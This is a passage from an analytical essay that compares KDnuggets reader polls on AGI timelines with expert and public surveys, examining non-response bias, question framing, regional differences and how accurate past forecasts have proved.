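Matching the expert survey would therefore add only two points. Asians would have to make up about 56% of voters to bring the median below 20 years. The comparison is slightly inexact because Grace's team recorded where people studied, while KDnuggets recorded the region voters were in.

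The Asian share in the second column varied from 10% to 23% between polls on the same website within eight months, and with this many votes, chance can't explain all of that variation. The readership may have changed, or different subjects may have attracted different readers. If the subject made the difference, then readers in the region that gave the earliest AGI dates were also unusually keen to vote on AGI, as we would expect with self-selection.

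### Non-response in the expert surveys

A survey with an invitation list can still be skewed by who replies. If the researchers Grace's team contacted in 2016 had been evenly split on some question, but those on one side had been one and a half times as likely to reply, 60% of the responses would have come from that side, as in the hypothetical KDnuggets case. AI Impacts suspects that several surveys in its catalogue over-represent people who expect human-level AI soon.

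Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would ignore their questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI who had given a keynote at their 2011 conference, was invited but wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He added that talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. He would presumably have given a very late date or ticked "never", so his refusal shifted the results slightly towards early HLMI.

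To find out what other non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors. They emailed each one personally and pressed for an answer. Three replied. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than that group's mean and median. The philosophy participant gave dates that were earlier than that group's mean but later than its median.

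Müller and Bostrom said the sample was too small for confident judgment, but they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates. That is fair, but the check could hardly have produced any, because the other 25 people had by then ignored or refused several requests, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's objection was probably among them.

The AGI conference participants gave the earliest median date and also had the highest response rate. This may be partly because Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised the conferences, so the participants knew who was asking, though the same was true of the philosophy conference, which had a lower response rate.

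Oren Etzioni, who suspected that Müller and Bostrom's sample was unusually bullish, ran his own survey in March 2016. He wrote to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and 80 replied. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, reports that none of them expected superintelligence within 10 years, 67.5% said more than 25 years and 25% said never. These results don't show that Müller and Bostrom's dates were too early, because superintelligence is a much higher bar than HLMI and "more than 25 years" could mean 2042 or 2500.

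Grace's team took more precautions. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, they explain that the invitation email didn't mention the survey's content or goals, so people couldn't decide whether to take part on the basis of their views about AI timelines. This is a real advantage over the KDnuggets poll, where readers saw the question before they decided to vote. The team also used public sources, such as academic websites and LinkedIn, to compare 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 people who hadn't responded. (The paper's headline figure is 352 respondents. The larger number may include people who didn't finish.)

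| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% |
| First degree from North America | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| Average number of citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |

Senior, well-known researchers were less likely to reply. Non-respondents had 65% more citations on average and two and a half more years in the field than respondents, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The team called the differences between the two groups small. That seems right for region, where the gaps could easily be due to chance.

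This probably didn't move the forecast much, because neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates respondents gave. Region did predict them. People who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates and were a little less likely to respond, which if anything made the 2016 forecast slightly too late.

None of this can show what the non-respondents believed about HLMI, and the team said it couldn't rule out bias from things it hadn't measured. Among respondents, 39% said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. That share may be normal for machine learning researchers, or people interested in the subject may have been more likely to finish the survey.

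### Experts, readers and the general public

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, put the same question to experts and to readers of a news article in January and February 2017, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. The experts were 200 authors from two AI conferences and 101 roboticists. The article, in The Conversation, was about an AI system that had beaten top poker players, and it ended by inviting readers to take the survey. The 548 readers who did were self-selected, like KDnuggets voters.

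| Chance of HLMI | AI experts | Roboticists | Article readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

The readers' 50% date was 22 years earlier than the AI experts'. It was within a year of 2040, the overall median from Müller and Bostrom's invited sample. As Walsh had expected, researchers outside the AGI community were more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's respondents.

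The experts' 90% dates are less reliable than the others. Respondents chose from a list of years that ended with 2100, "after 2100" and "never", so the medians of 2109 and 2118 depend on an assumption about how far "after 2100" extends. There is also some doubt about how many readers answered the HLMI question. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* points out that Walsh's results on jobs cover only 473 of the 548 readers, without explanation. The HLMI question came last, after respondents had judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk, so some readers may have dropped out before reaching it.

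Walsh's readers differed from the experts in more than expertise. They had just read about a victory for AI and a prediction that 47% of American jobs were at risk, which could easily make HLMI seem closer. People who click through to a survey on automation may also already expect a lot of it. Walsh's data can't separate the effects of expertise, the article and self-selection.

A survey of the general public is a useful comparison, because its respondents hadn't come to it through an article or a website about AI. For GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), part of a January 2019 report, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined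 the answers in the same way as Grace's team, the public gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2026, 35 years before the date in the 2016 expert survey.

So non-experts can give early dates even when they haven't sought out a poll on AI, which makes self-selection unlikely to be the whole explanation for Walsh's readers. The question format doesn't explain the public's early date either, because Zhang and Dafoe gave people fixed years and asked for probabilities, and that format produced later dates in Grace's surveys. Some people say "about 50%" when they have no idea, which is a more serious concern because such an answer for 2028 would pull the public's date forward.

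Zhang and Dafoe's definition was easier to meet than Grace's, but they doubted that this could explain such a large gap, partly because a July 2017 pilot that they said used Grace's definition had found similar results. But the wording they quote from the pilot describes AI with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is far less demanding than Grace's definition. The pilot therefore doesn't show how the public would answer Grace's question, and the definition may explain more of the gap than they thought.

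GovAI also reported results for the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering. Their median probability was 50% for 2028, close to the public's 54%, and the same as the public's for 2038. For 2068 it was 73%, well below the 88% for the whole sample. They were still more optimistic than the experts in Grace's survey. Many KDnuggets voters had some technical training but only a year or two in the field, so they probably had more in common with this group than with researchers who publish conference papers.

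## Where the results agree and differ on a common scale

KDnuggets published its AGI results on 5 January 2018 and called a range of 20 to 50 years "in line with predictions from other experts". Counted from that month, the range runs from 2038 to 2068. The central dates of the three invited surveys available by then all fall inside it: 2040 for Müller and Bostrom, and 2061 for both the 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and Walsh's AI experts. The statement was therefore correct, but the thirty-year range was wide enough to include surveys whose central dates differed by 21 years.

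Other groups of experts gave quite different answers. At the 2006 Dartmouth conference, where people chose from ranges much as KDnuggets readers did, 41% thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Fewer than one in five said 50 years or less, compared with two thirds of KDnuggets voters.

By contrast, nearly 40% of those polled at a 2018 conference on human-level AI in Prague expected AGI in 5 to 10 years, and only 2% said never, according to Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018). SingularityNET, an AI startup, and GoodAI, a company that researches general AI, ran the poll.

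In the same year, Martin Ford asked 23 leading figures in AI, for a book of interviews, by what year there would be at least a 50% chance that AGI exists. Eighteen answered, with guesses from 2029 (Ray Kurzweil) to 2200 (Rodney Brooks). The average was 2099, 18 years later than Müller and Bostrom's 2081, which is the fair comparison because it is also an average.

### Turning the poll into a date

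The surveys report a year and KDnuggets reported ranges, but the votes allow a rough conversion.

1. Adding the two earliest answers, 22.5% and 20.1%, gives 42.6% of votes for 20 years or less.
2. The median is at 50%, so it takes another 7.4 points from the 23.9% who chose 21 to 50 years.
3. That is 7.4 / 23.9, or 31%, of the votes in that range. If they spread evenly over its 30 years, 31% of them fall in the first 9.3 years.
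4. The median is therefore 20 + 9.3 = 29.3 years after January 2018, or 2047.

This median counts "never" as later than any date. Müller and Bostrom left "never" out of their averages. Doing the same here leaves 88.3% of the votes and moves the median to about 22 years, or 2040.

Step 3 assumes that votes are spread evenly within the range, which is probably slightly wrong, because votes thin out with distance across the poll as a whole. If they also thin out within the range, so that as many people had 20 to 25 years in mind as 40 to 50, the two medians would be 2044 and 2039. Chance matters about as much, because each percentage point moves the median by about 15 months. Even a perfectly random sample of 1,200 readers could give a median three or four years too early or too late.

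| Source | When asked | Central date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2040 | 27–28 |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| KDnuggets, all votes | Published January 2018 | 2047 | 29 |
| KDnuggets, without "never" | Published January 2018 | 2040 | 22 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The readers and the researchers both gave 2047, but this match doesn't confirm the poll, because the researchers answered nearly six years later, when ChatGPT was already out, and for a harder target. Researchers surveyed closer to the time of the poll gave later dates, 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, and concluded in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that HLMI forecasts had been stable. An expert survey in January 2018 would therefore probably have given a date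 around 2060, about 13 years after the readers' date.

The match may not have lasted, either. Results from the fourth wave of Grace's survey, held in December 2024, are public. The full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with "sooner than we thought", which suggests the experts' date has moved earlier again.

Some of the agreement may simply reflect a habit of placing human-level AI about 25 years ahead. The readers' median was 29 or 22 years ahead, and the 2023 researchers' date was 24 years ahead. Only the 2016 survey, at 45 years, doesn't fit this pattern.

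### Why the dates differ

The results differ partly because the surveys defined their targets differently. KDnuggets defined AGI as able to do any intellectual task a person can, which is broader than Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" but leaves out manual work. This is an easier target than the HLMI of Grace's team, because the machine doesn't have to do physical work, outperform people or cost less than they do. The definitions alone would therefore lead us to expect an earlier date from KDnuggets readers. Grace's team deliberately made its definition stricter because, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it feared that people had taken the older one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

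Leaving out physical work probably explains little of the gap, though. In 2016 the researchers expected machines to fold laundry in 5.6 years and assemble any LEGO set in 8.4. The three most distant of their 32 milestones were all intellectual: writing a bestseller (33 years), matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition (33.8) and producing publishable mathematical research (43.4). If researchers thought intellectual work would take machines longest, asking them about AGI without manual work wouldn't have made their date much earlier. The conditions on cost and on outperforming people may matter more, but none of these surveys varied them separately.

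KDnuggets also asked for a single answer, while the surveys asked for several points on a probability curve. A voter who believes AGI could come fairly soon but might take very long has no obvious single date to give. Suppose this voter's beliefs follow a gamma curve, the type Grace's team used, with a shape parameter of 2 and a peak at 15 years. The most likely arrival time is then 15 years, but the chance of arrival reaches 50% only in year 25, and the average arrival time is 30 years. The same voter could therefore tick "11–20 years" by reporting the most likely time, or "21–50 years" by reporting either of the other two.

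This could easily shift the result by a few years. If a quarter of those who chose 11 to 20 years were reporting the peak of such a curve, and we moved them to the next range, the readers' median would go from 2047 to about 2051. The surveys have a similar problem. The 2061 in the table comes from averaging everyone's curves. AI Impacts also asked some people for the year with a 50% chance, as Müller and Bostrom had, and their median answer was 2057. Using that figure removes four of the 14 years between the 2016 researchers' estimate and the readers'.

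The "never" votes are hard to compare because the KDnuggets poll offered that answer once, without specifying a probability, and 11.7% of voters chose it. Müller and Bostrom's survey offered it separately for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and 1.2%, 4.1% and 16.5% of the experts chose it, respectively. KDnuggets readers therefore seem more sceptical than the experts when compared at the 50% level, but not at the 90% level.

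Within the expert survey, doubt also depended on the question. When asked which research approaches might lead to HLMI, 17.8% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only seven people then said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%, so more than 20 seem to have ruled out every method and then named a year.

How we treat the "never" votes matters more for the comparison. If we exclude them from both groups, the readers and the experts both give 2040, although the readers were polled about five years after the experts. This match depends on which experts we choose, since the most-cited AI authors in the same survey gave 2050.

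Neither format is precise enough to support an argument about a five-year gap. Müller and Bostrom's respondents could pick any year up to 5000, but people like round numbers, and the medians of three of the four groups were 2040, 2050 and 2050. If we convert the surveys to KDnuggets' ranges, every row of the table falls in the thirty-year range "21–50 years" and the disagreement disappears.

All these differences are small compared with the effect of framing in Grace's 2016 survey, where the forecast was 45 years when the question was about every task and 122 when it was about every occupation. That 77-year gap is more than five times the 14 years between the KDnuggets readers' date and the same survey's HLMI date. On KDnuggets' form, the first forecast would be "21–50 years" and the second "more than 100 years". The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities also made a difference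 of 17 years in 2023. Because wording can change researchers' forecasts this much, a 14-year gap between researchers and readers is very weak evidence about the effect of expertise.

### Asia, Europe and North America

The regional results agree better than the dates do, at least for Asia. Asian voters at KDnuggets gave earlier dates than other voters, and in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 expert surveys, researchers who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates than those who had studied in North America. Such different samples are unlikely to share this pattern by accident, so it is some evidence that the KDnuggets votes reflect real opinions and not idle clicking.

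Europeans and North Americans gave similar answers in KDnuggets' polling, but researchers from the two regions differed widely. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace's team ran a regression on the logarithm of each person's expected wait for HLMI, controlling for gender, citations, seniority and question format. Compared with Asia, the coefficient was 0.52 for Europe and 1.05 for North America. This means researchers educated in Europe expected to wait about 1.7 times (e^0.52) as long as those educated in Asia, and those educated in North America about 2.9 times (e^1.05) as long.

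Differences in how KDnuggets and Grace's survey recorded region may explain some of this. A researcher who studied in Beijing and works in Seattle counts as Asian in Grace's survey, but a KDnuggets voter with the same history would count as North American. Enough voters like that would pull the North American answers at KDnuggets towards earlier dates. The expert figures also rest on only 58 people from Europe and 64 from North America, and Asian respondents didn't give the earliest dates on every question. Europeans gave the shortest estimate for when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, at 80 years, compared with 109 for Asians and 124 for North Americans.

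### How accurate the forecasts have been

One KDnuggets forecast is old enough to check. In May 2015, 51% of voters expected software to take over most expert-level data science tasks by May 2025.

Later tests of AI agents suggest that the forecast date was too early. *AgentDS Technical Report* (March 2026) describes a competition on data science problems from particular fields. Agents working alone did poorly on problems that required knowledge of the field, especially if they had to combine different kinds of data, and people working with AI beat both people and AI on their own. *LongDS-Bench* (May 2026) reported that agents failed at long data analyses. The agents in these tests benefited from up to a year of progress after the May 2025 deadline. If they still couldn't do this work unaided, software had not taken over most of it by the deadline.

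Whether the poll was right depends on what "expert-level" means. Piatetsky-Shapiro suggested that it covers whatever PhD-level data scientists did in 2015. Much of that was presumably writing code, trying out models and tuning them, and *AgentDS Technical Report* accepts that AI may increasingly automate the routine parts of the job. Someone who counts tasks one by one could argue that most had been automated by 2025, or very nearly, but anyone who thinks the expert's real task is to choose the question and judge whether the answer makes sense would say that the poll was wrong.

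People also disagree about whether a task counts as automated if someone has to check the output. Models have improved since these tests. An error of a year or two would be small for a ten-year forecast.

Expert forecasts have a longer record because Grace's team asked about specific milestones. In 2016 the researchers surveyed expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, so many of those dates have passed. Some were too early. For example, the researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about the end of 2021, but in 2023 researchers still placed this in the future. Grace and colleagues found that between 2016 and the later waves, forecasts moved later for 15 of 18 comparable tasks and earlier for the other three.

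Some of those delays came shortly before AI reached the milestone. The 2016 forecast for writing simple Python programs was 2024. By 2022 researchers had moved it to about 2027, but AI could do it within a year or so.

The least accurate forecasts were in mathematics. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median researcher in the December 2024 wave expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast. The 2016 forecast for publishable mathematical research was 2059. That milestone required AI to come up with theorems and prove them, and AI has already met the requirement for proving them.

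Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September.

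This is one person's tally, and it relies heavily on benchmarks, where progress has been fastest. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. But the errors in capability forecasts were large and mostly in the same direction.

The American public's answers cast doubt on the idea that KDnuggets readers saw something in 2018 that the researchers had missed. The readers did give an earlier date, the researchers later moved towards it, and AI then outran many of the researchers' forecasts. But in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the public gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2026, far earlier than the KDnuggets median, while Todd found that the public's forecasts of measured progress were among the slowest. These two results come from different people in different years, so they don't settle the matter, but they suggest that people can name an early date for human-level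 AI without having much sense of how fast AI is improving.

KDnuggets never asked its readers to date a range of tasks, which would have shown whether they could tell those that came early, such as mathematics, from those that didn't, such as laundry. In 2015 they probably gave too early a date for their own profession, and in 2020 they pushed it back by three or four years. That fits a general lean towards early dates better than it fits foresight. If AGI arrives before 2047, the readers will have been closer than the researchers of 2016, but so will anyone else who tends to predict early dates. The first deadline in the AGI poll is January 2028, the latest date that fits the answer "10 years or less", which 22.5% chose.
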